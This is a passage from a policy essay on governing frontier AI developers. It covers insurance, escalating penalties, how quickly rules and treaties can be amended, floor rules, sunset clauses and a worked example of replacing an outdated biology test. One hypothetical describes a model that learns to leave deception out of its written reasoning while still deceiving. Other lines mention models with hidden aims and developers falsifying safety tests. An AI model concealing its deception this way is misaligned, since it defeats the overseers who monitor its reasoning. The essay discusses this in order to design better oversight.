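Publicity is a penalty that costs the body almost nothing, but it gives companies a reason to obey only if the body is willing to name them. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. Kahn reports that it labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

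### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to pay when a customer breaks the terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when those efforts outweigh the moral hazard and reduce harm overall.

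Cristian Trout argues that how much good insurers can do depends partly on how badly companies would behave without insurance. A company has too little reason to prevent a disaster if it can't pay for the damage, is racing for customers, or is run by overconfident founders. Insurers can help most in such cases, and Trout finds these problems in frontier AI. Insurers can do much less about ordinary product faults, because customers already punish those.

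The insurer also has to be able and willing to use its influence. Sceptics point to insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers, or that encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information from possible plaintiffs. Trout therefore recommends that government require cover specifically for catastrophes, rather than impose a general requirement to buy insurance, and that it encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual. A developer couldn't satisfy the requirement with an insurer it owned that covered only itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research.

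A mutual insurer gives competitors a reason to watch one another. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused $2 billion of insured damage, each of the other four would lose $400 million. They would want to know about skipped tests before a disaster, and would have the expertise to recognise them. But they might also agree that some expensive precaution was unnecessary, so the rule-keeping body should still set the minimum requirements.

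Higher premiums alone would probably not deter a developer from skipping safety tests. Suppose a policy covers $2 billion of damage, and skipping the tests gains the developer $400 million but raises the annual chance of a claim from 1 to 2 per cent. The insurer's expected payout rises by only $20 million a year, so a premium increase to match would be far smaller than the gain. Refusing cover would be a much stronger deterrent if the law forbids a developer to operate without it. But the insurer would then effectively decide who may build frontier AI, so a public agency should supervise its decisions.

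Thomas is more sceptical about how much insurers can do. Private nuclear insurers together provide policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for one airliner, and the government adds another layer because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. Insurers eventually reduced their customers' exposure to cyberattacks, but mainly by making them adopt old precautions such as installing updates promptly. Similar requirements would help AI developers with poor basic security, but they wouldn't help anyone work out how to test a new model for hidden aims.

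### Starting with persuasion and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion and escalate only when a company doesn't cooperate. They picture the penalties as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the base and the harshest and rarest at the top. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

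An AI body's pyramid could have five levels:

1. A private warning with a deadline for fixing the problem.
2. A published finding and extra inspections at the developer's expense.
3. A fine that grows every day until the developer complies.
4. Suspension of the model, or a ban on releasing new ones.
5. Loss of permission to develop or sell frontier models.

Punishing every mistake harshly makes companies hide their mistakes and call their lawyers, but never going beyond persuasion lets the worst companies exploit the rest. The pyramid avoids both problems by treating cooperative companies gently and making it clear to stubborn ones that penalties will escalate. *Policing pollution*, the Australian Institute of Criminology's study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most companies may keep to a voluntary code only if somebody can coerce the minority who don't.

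A regulator whose only penalty is the most severe one will struggle to enforce minor rules, because closing a company over a late report would be absurd and companies know it won't happen. Responsible Care had the opposite problem, since it used plenty of persuasion but didn't use its power to expel members. INPO had several penalties in between, from a bad grade to a call for new management, and the NRC could go further.

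The pyramid suits breaches that a regulator can correct over several rounds, but not those where the first breach could be catastrophic, because a private warning is no use after a model has helped someone release a virus. An emergency power like ARI's 72-hour order should therefore be separate from punishment, so that an agency can use it even if the developer has done nothing wrong. Deliberate falsification of a test for biological weapons should go straight to the third level or above.

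### When the government needs the developer

A severe penalty may also lack credibility because imposing it would do too much harm to the country. Suppose evaluators find that a developer falsified its safety tests, but its models help run the country's hospitals, tax system and military logistics. Suspending the models would disrupt all three. The developer knows this, so it doesn't take the threat seriously.

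Prosecutors had a similar problem with accounting firms. In 2002 a court convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the collapse had left only four large firms to audit most big American companies. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 that it had helped rich clients evade tax, a conviction might have left three. The Justice Department instead settled with KPMG, which paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and promised good behaviour.

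Deterrence also depends on how likely the government is to impose a penalty, so a smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one. If a breach is worth $400 million to a developer and has a one in four chance of being detected, a ban that would cost the developer $20 billion doesn't deter it when there is only a 5 per cent chance that the government would go through with the ban, because the expected cost is $250 million. A $2 billion fine that the government would impose nine times out of ten does deter it, because the expected cost is $450 million.

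Governments sometimes act drastically against a leading developer, as with the order that led to the shutdown of Fable 5. But that order is limited evidence, because American agencies didn't have to give up models they relied on.

Narrower penalties would make the threat more believable. A regulator could stop the developer from releasing new models or taking new customers while existing services continued. It could order the company to return to an earlier model that had passed its tests. It could also bar the executives responsible from running a frontier developer, much as FINRA bars individual brokers, without shutting off the hospitals' software. The law could make some fines automatic, so that officials who wanted to spare a favoured company would have to waive them publicly and give reasons.

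In the worst cases, a court could put an independent administrator in charge of the company. Congress did something similar for large financial firms in 2010, when it allowed a federal agency to wind them down outside ordinary bankruptcy. Taylor and Wolak note that people disagree about whether this made government bailouts less likely or more likely. Running an AI company without its managers would be harder than running a bank without them, because the administrator would need engineers who understood the models and were willing to stay.

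Governments can also reduce their dependence on any one developer before a crisis. Any agency that uses a frontier model for essential work could keep a contract with a second developer and practise switching to it once a year. The exercise would cost money, and some systems would probably fail it. Officials would then know which suspensions they couldn't yet carry out, and could fix those systems first.

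## Amending the rules as AI changes

A government's willingness to suspend a developer's models does little good if the rules are obsolete. If a rule requires only that a model pass a biology test from two years earlier, a developer whose model passes has complied, however dangerous the model is, and the government has nothing to penalise. Somebody has to update the rules quickly enough to keep up with the models, without giving companies a quick way to weaken them.

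### How far a slow rule falls behind

If a developer releases a more capable model every four months, a rule that takes three years to change will be nine generations behind by the time the new version applies, and a rule that takes two years will be six behind. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates for his standards body, which would keep its rules less than one generation behind.

In 2026, a frontier developer releases a new model roughly every four months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had released newer models by the time METR's reviews of its risk report appeared in October and November. A body that oversees several companies sees new models more often. If five developers each release one every four months, at evenly spaced times, a new frontier model arrives about every 24 days.

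Counting releases is a crude measure, because some are small improvements and others are large jumps. Many rules also need little updating, such as whistleblower protections, which work the same way whatever the models can do. Delay does the most harm to rules that depend on a model's abilities, such as the test score at which a developer must add stronger safeguards.

### What 50 interviews found about international standards

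The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write a standard. If a new model comes out every four months, between four and a half and nine generations pass in that time. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* to find out how much organisations like ISO can contribute. Some of the experts write AI standards, some use them, and others work for competing bodies. The study's test case was bias in language models.

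Much of the delay comes from the need for consensus. Efforts to include more people have added to the delay, because newcomers join late and reopen questions that the group had almost settled. One interviewee estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. But keeping newcomers out would leave the work to those who can afford to do it full time. Another interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

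Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi advise ISO and similar organisations to standardise "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and to leave "leading-edge" ones to faster partners such as the AI safety institutes. An ISO standard could require a developer to test for biological risk, keep records and name someone responsible, while a safety institute supplied the current test. ISO has quicker procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI, and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier.

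Bias is an unusually contentious test case. One interviewee pointed out that applying a standard based on an American rule of thumb about fair hiring would be illegal in Britain. Governments probably disagree less about whether a model should help someone make a virus, so they might agree on the purpose of a biology rule faster. But the science of testing for that danger is less settled, so a biology rule is an even better candidate for a fast partner.

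The division of labour gives the partner a lot of power, because whoever writes the detailed test largely decides which models pass. An industry consortium in that role would need the same safeguards against capture as the rule-keeping body itself. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who proposed a dedicated standards organisation for advanced AI, wanted it to be able to start or update a standard very quickly. A commenter on their proposal said that standards usually spread the leaders' practices to everyone else and rarely change what the leaders do. This is a harder problem, because rules for frontier developers have to change the leaders' own practices.

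### How late standards delayed a European law

The EU's AI Act puts demanding duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The Act states these duties in general terms and relies on two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the details. A company that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Roberts and Ziosi note that the two organisations couldn't simply copy ISO's international standards, because some were inadequate for the Act.

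The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, which left companies facing duties from August 2026 without an agreed way to meet them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, citing the missing standards as a main reason. The EU agreed in 2026 to move most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028.

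The delay had other causes besides the missing standards. Some governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties, and many companies wanted a delay anyway, though the missing standards gave them a good argument for one. The separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, helped by a Code of Practice that took less than a year to write.

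A law that relies on standards should specify what applies if they are late. Otherwise, a company that dislikes a duty benefits from every month the standards committee spends arguing, even if the company did nothing to cause the delay. The law could, for example, require companies to follow the best available published method and explain their choice.

### FINRA's two tracks

FINRA has an ordinary procedure for changing its rules and a faster one for certain changes. FINRA and the U.S. Code describe the ordinary procedure, which has five main steps:

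1. FINRA's staff draft the change and usually show it to committees of member firms. The board then authorises it, sometimes after asking the public for comments for one or two months.
2. FINRA files the change with the SEC, which publishes it and generally allows 21 days for comments.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if it extends the period, the SEC approves the change, rejects it or opens formal proceedings.
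4. If it opens proceedings, it has to decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension.
5. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved.

The SEC sometimes uses much of the 240 days it has to decide on a FINRA proposal. In July 2024 it extended its deadline for deciding on a proposal to cut the time for reporting certain trades from 15 minutes to one minute. The 240-day limit is about as long as two model generations, not counting the time FINRA takes to prepare a proposal.

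On the fast track, a change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it. The U.S. Code allows this for fees, interpretations of existing rules, FINRA's own administration and other categories the SEC specifies. The SEC can suspend the change within 60 days. If it does, it must decide the matter through formal proceedings.

FINRA (2025) used the fast track for a rule change that gives firms time to seek a stay from the SEC before certain sanctions take effect. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2025), FINRA filed the change on 4 June 2025. It became operative 30 days later. The timing of a sanction matters a good deal to the firm that receives it, so the fast track handles more than clerical corrections.

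Thomas would copy both tracks for AI and put updates to test benchmarks on the fast one. His plan has to satisfy the courts that require an agency to control a private body's rules. The safest way to do that is for the agency to approve in advance what the body may change by itself. For example, the body could change the questions in a test but not the level of risk the test is meant to detect.

### The ozone treaty's adjustments and amendments

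International agreements usually change more slowly, because each government has to ratify a change before it is bound. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, members can change the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", without ratification. Adding a new chemical still takes a full amendment.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires its secretariat to send any proposed adjustment to every government at least six months before they meet to decide on it. Governments must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the adjustment needs the support of two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adopted adjustment binds every member six months after official notification, even those that voted against it.

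Governments meeting in Quito adopted one adjustment on 9 November 2018. The United Nations notified members on 21 December (*Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018), and the change took effect on 21 June 2019. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took at least 13 months.

Under the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), an amendment also needs a two-thirds vote if there is no consensus, but it binds only the governments that ratify it. In October 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases, to the treaty. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect and did so on 1 January 2019, according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*. Nearly ten years after the Kigali meeting, Madagascar became the 174th member to ratify it, according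 to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The treaty has 198 members, so 24 were still not bound by the amendment.

The same division would suit an international AI agreement. Governments could lower the threshold for a risk it already covers without ratifying the change, but they would have to ratify the addition of a new risk.

The Protocol's original voting rule required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 governments replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and other countries, in an amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat. An AI agreement that weighted votes by computing power would have a similar flaw, because the United States, with about 75 per cent of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, could block every change alone. The 1990 reform is also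 a useful precedent because it followed the slow procedure. If a majority could use the fast track to change the fast track's own voting rule, it could remove whatever protection the rule gave the minority.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Amendments to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, used to take effect only after enough governments had explicitly accepted them. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version, and none received enough acceptances. In the 1974 version, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, introduced "tacit acceptance", which counts governments as accepting an amendment unless they object.

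A committee of the treaty's members adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote and sends it to every government. The amendment passes after two years unless more than a third of the governments, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Under the treaty text that i-law reproduces, the committee can set a different period of at least one year, also by a two-thirds vote. According to IMO's *Conventions*, amendments usually take effect after 18 to 24 months.

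Some changes take much longer. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* describes a four-year cycle for bringing amendments into force, with shorter periods in exceptional circumstances. A predictable schedule helps shipbuilders and owners because rebuilding a ship is expensive. The committee adopted one amendment in November 2020 that took effect about 38 months later, on 1 January 2024. IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation II-1/12* (2020) invited governments to apply it sooner.

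Tacit acceptance would help an international AI body because most governments have few experts who could study every amendment, and some would never reply. But the same shortage means that a government's silence may not show agreement, since it may not have noticed the change. The body could reduce this risk by sending each government a short explanation of who would gain from an amendment and which rules it would loosen.

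### Adding nerve agents to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its schedules also list chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents not on the schedules. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals.

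A full amendment to the Convention fails if a single government votes against it. The lists have an easier procedure:

1. The head of the organisation that oversees the treaty evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it.
2. The organisation's executive council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival. It needs two thirds of all its members.
3. If the council recommends the change, every government has 90 days to object. If none does, the change passes.
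4. If any government objects, the annual conference decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.
5. The change binds every member 180 days after official notification.

The council backed the proposal in January 2019, but an objection sent it to the conference. In November the conference adopted it by consensus, together with a revised Russian proposal, and both took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took almost 20 months and would probably have ended about eight months sooner without the objection. These were the first changes to the lists since the Convention took effect in 1997.

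Novichoks were already illegal as weapons throughout those 20 months because the general ban doesn't depend on the lists. AI rules could work the same way. A general duty to look for dangerous capabilities and deal with them would still apply after a particular test became outdated. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar standard, under which a developer can't conclude that its system is safe just because it has completed a checklist.

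| Procedure | Consent required | Time | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, fast track | None beforehand, but the SEC can suspend | 30 days in the 2025 case | A quarter |
| FINRA, ordinary track | SEC approval, or its silence | Up to 240 days from publication | Up to 2 |
| Ozone adjustment | Consensus, or two thirds with both majorities | At least 13 months in the 2018 case | More than 3 |
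| Chemical weapons lists | No objection, or a conference vote | Almost 20 months in the 2018 case | 5 |
| Shipping, tacit acceptance | Two thirds to adopt, then too few objections to block | Usually 18 to 24 months, and 38 in the 2020 case | 5 to 9 |

All three international procedures are much faster than waiting for every government to ratify an amendment, but none is fast enough to keep a test of frontier models up to date. An international AI body would therefore have to agree on what a test must achieve and let a technical group replace the test itself.

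### Matching the speed to the rule

| What changes | Who decides | Reasonable time |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and rights, such as the risks covered, appeals and voting rules | The legislature, or governments by treaty | A year or more |
| Thresholds and required safeguards | The body's board, with the agency's approval | Three to eight months |
| Test questions, practice models and software | A technical committee, with the agency able to suspend | Days to weeks |

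Purposes and rights should change slowly because they don't depend on the latest model, and because the public and developers must be able to rely on them. ARI's blueprint for federal regulation would write five areas of risk into the statute and let the regulator add areas but not remove any.

A threshold takes longer to change than a test because somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and a change can cost developers a lot of money. ARI would have the regulator review its computing threshold on a fixed cycle, and would prefer to eventually replace it with one based on capabilities. The EU's procedure is about the right speed for this. The Commission can itself change the AI Act's computing threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months.

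A fixed review cycle could miss a sudden jump in ability, particularly if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves. ARI would require developers to report how far they have automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. A regulator could use those reports to bring a review forward.

Test questions need the fastest amendment procedure. If a secret set leaks, the body should be able to replace it within a week. It should keep a reserve of questions ready, because writing and checking good ones takes far longer than voting on them.

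### How a fast track can weaken a rule

A technical change to a test can change how strict a rule is, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards if it answers at least 60 per cent of the questions in a biology test correctly. If the committee replaces the easiest questions with much harder ones and leaves the threshold at 60, the rule may look stricter, but a model that used to score 65 might score 40 and no longer need the safeguards.

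Small changes can also add up. If each quarterly update reduces the share of planted dangers that a test finds by one percentage point, the share falls from 95 per cent to 83 per cent in three years. Each drop would go unnoticed because, with 100 planted dangers, chance would typically move the result by about two points. The body should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it.

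When the SEC suspends a rule change made on FINRA's fast track, the change remains valid for the time it was in effect. This would be dangerous for AI. If an AI body loosened a rule on such a track, a developer could lawfully release a model the next day, and a suspension seven weeks later would come too late to stop the release. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them.

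Governments also use fast procedures to loosen rules, as they did in the Quito adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* sets out new exceptions to the limits on certain chemicals, including for servicing older fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns with medical sprays. The exceptions look narrow and sensible, and governments adopted them openly after six months' notice. An AI body will need exceptions too, but it should have to argue for them in public.

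A simple protection is to let stricter rules take effect immediately and make looser ones wait for the agency's approval. The body would need an objective way to tell them apart, such as applying the old and new rules to the same past models and the same practice models with planted dangers. If the new rules cleared any model that the old ones had stopped, the change would count as a loosening and need approval.

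The body should also publish its reasons for every change, including what evidence prompted it, who asked for it and how past models would have scored under each version. It may have to keep the test questions secret. A looser rule shouldn't apply to a model already under review. Otherwise, a developer with a failing model would have a strong reason to lobby for a looser rule.

### Floor rules, and the mistakes they can preserve

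A floor rule lets amendments raise a safety requirement but not lower it. ARI wants one because companies can currently weaken their own safety commitments whenever they like. Its floor would protect the margin of safety rather than each technical requirement. A regulator could relax a technical standard if research made that safe, but it couldn't leave the public with a smaller margin than the previous cycle set.

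This distinction is useful when the regulator can measure the margin, for example by checking that a shorter test still finds as many planted dangers as the old one. Measuring the margin is much harder for loss of control, because nobody knows how to plant realistic versions of every kind of hidden aim that matters. A cautious regulator might then keep every existing requirement because it couldn't prove that any was unnecessary.

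A floor rule, which bars amendments that weaken existing safeguards, would be a mistake if it protected the wording of a requirement that turned out to do harm. Suppose a rule required developers to penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentioned deceiving someone. Researchers might later find that the penalty taught models to leave the deception out of their reasoning while still carrying it out. The requirement would then be making dangerous models harder to detect, but the floor rule would keep it in place because repealing it would look like removing a safeguard.

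Two safety requirements can also conflict. Requiring developers to publish full test results helps outside scientists check the results, but it may also help attackers learn which methods work. Publishing less would weaken one protection and strengthen another, and a strict floor gives no way to choose between them.

A floor could also discourage good rules. If directors know they can never withdraw a requirement, they may hesitate to try one that is promising but uncertain. The body could adopt such a requirement for a 12-month trial, during which it wouldn't count towards the floor. The board would then have to confirm it or publish its reasons for dropping it.

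Repealing a permanent requirement should be difficult but possible. The rules could require two evaluators from different organisations to find that repeal would leave the public at least as safe. Repeal could then need the votes of nine of the 13 directors, including most of the public directors, and the agency's approval. This would let the body correct a proven mistake while making it hard for a group of developers to remove a requirement by falsely claiming it was a mistake.

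### Sunset clauses and emergency powers

Under a sunset clause, a law or body ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress reauthorised it. Nine years is about 27 model generations, so some of the scheme's assumptions will be out of date by then. ARI would spread reviews of the scheme's functions over the later years, and have the Government Accountability Office review each function before the scheme ends. A sunset clause can also win votes from legislators who fear creating a permanent bureaucracy.

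The weakness of an expiry date is that a useful law can end because nobody acts. In July 2023 the programme that regulated security at high-risk American chemical plants expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate didn't pass the extension in time. An AI law could lapse the same way during an argument about something else, and developers that disliked it would only have to prevent a vote. ARI's plan leaves stricter state laws in place, so a lapse wouldn't remove every rule.

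Short expiry dates suit technical rules better than institutions. A test could expire after a year unless the committee confirmed that it still worked, while the general duty to look for dangers remained in force. The body itself should probably last until the legislature abolishes it. If Congress insists on an end date, it could keep the existing rules in force for a further year so that a missed vote didn't end them immediately.

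Emergency powers deal with dangers that can't wait even for a fast track. ARI's 72-hour order applies to a particular developer's activities. If the government asks a court to extend the order, it stays in force while the court decides, but under ARI's proposal it lapses if the court hasn't ruled within a fixed period. The statute should also stop officials from reissuing the same order every three days, because that would let them avoid the court.

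Sometimes the emergency affects every developer, for instance when researchers discover a way around a safeguard that all of them use. The U.S. Code lets the SEC put a rule change into effect immediately if this appears necessary to protect investors, as long as the ordinary filing follows promptly. An AI agency could have a similar power to impose a temporary rule on the whole industry. The rule could expire after 90 days unless it had gone through the normal procedure, and developers could challenge it in court.

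Emergency powers should normally be used only to tighten rules. A government at war, or one that believed a rival was about to overtake it, might want to waive a safety test for a model it urgently needed. A waiver may occasionally be justified, but it should require a separate legislative vote or court approval, because a developer in a hurry would also claim that its model was urgently needed.

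### Replacing a biology test that has become too easy

Suppose the body has a 200-question biology test. A model that answers fewer than 120 correctly counts as low-risk, and one that answers 120 or more needs stronger safeguards and a slower laboratory trial before release. Models scored between 70 and 150 when the body adopted the test, but every new model now scores above 190. The test can't distinguish a model with good textbook knowledge from one that could guide a weapons programme, so both have to go through the same expensive trial. Anthropic had a similar problem when its models passed most of its quick tests.

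The charter shouldn't rely on someone deciding to complain. It could require action whenever three models in a row answer more than 180 questions correctly. The evaluator who records the third score would have to report it, and the process would run as follows:

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An evaluator records the third score above 180 | Nobody, because the trigger is automatic |
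| 5 | The body announces that the test is out of date, and a temporary rule begins | The body's staff, under the charter |
| 35 | A technical committee finishes trying harder questions from its reserve on past models and practice models | Seven specialists, none employed by a developer |
| 50 | After two weeks of comments, the committee adopts the new questions | Five of the seven specialists |
| 80 | A 30-day public comment period on the new threshold ends | Nobody yet |
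| 90 | The board votes on the threshold | Nine of the 13 directors |
| 135 | The agency's 45-day review ends | The agency |

The new questions would come into use on day 50, less than half a model generation after the trigger, and the agency could suspend them until day 110. Developers would see a description of the questions and how past models had scored, but not the questions themselves. Outside biologists with security clearance could examine the full set.

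Setting the new threshold takes longer because 120 correct answers on the old test aren't equivalent to 120 on the new one. The committee might find that past models that gave novices substantial help in laboratory trials answered at least 80 of the new questions, while the others answered fewer than 60. A threshold of 60 would catch every dangerous model in that sample, but might also catch some harmless models outside it. A threshold of 80 would produce fewer false alarms, but might miss a slightly weaker model that was still dangerous. The board and the agency should choose between these figures, because the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable.

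The temporary rule's most important effect is on developers' incentives. If the low-risk category stayed open until the agency approved a new threshold, a developer could use the new questions to claim a low score against the old threshold of 120. Under the temporary rule, every new frontier model needs the stronger safeguards and the laboratory trial, whatever it scores. A developer that expects its model to fall below the new threshold will therefore want the board to vote quickly. If the agency misses its deadline, the temporary rule should continue. The SEC's default, which treats a missed deadline as approval, would be risky for a change that might exempt some models from safeguards.

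The temporary rule will delay some harmless models. A developer that already has good safeguards would lose little more than the time needed for the trial, but a small company might have to pay for both the safeguards and the trial, so the body could use part of its levy to help. It should also publish how many models the rule delayed and how many of them fell below the new threshold. If nearly all of them did, the trigger of 180 is probably too cautious for a test at that level, and the board can change it through the same procedure it used for the threshold.
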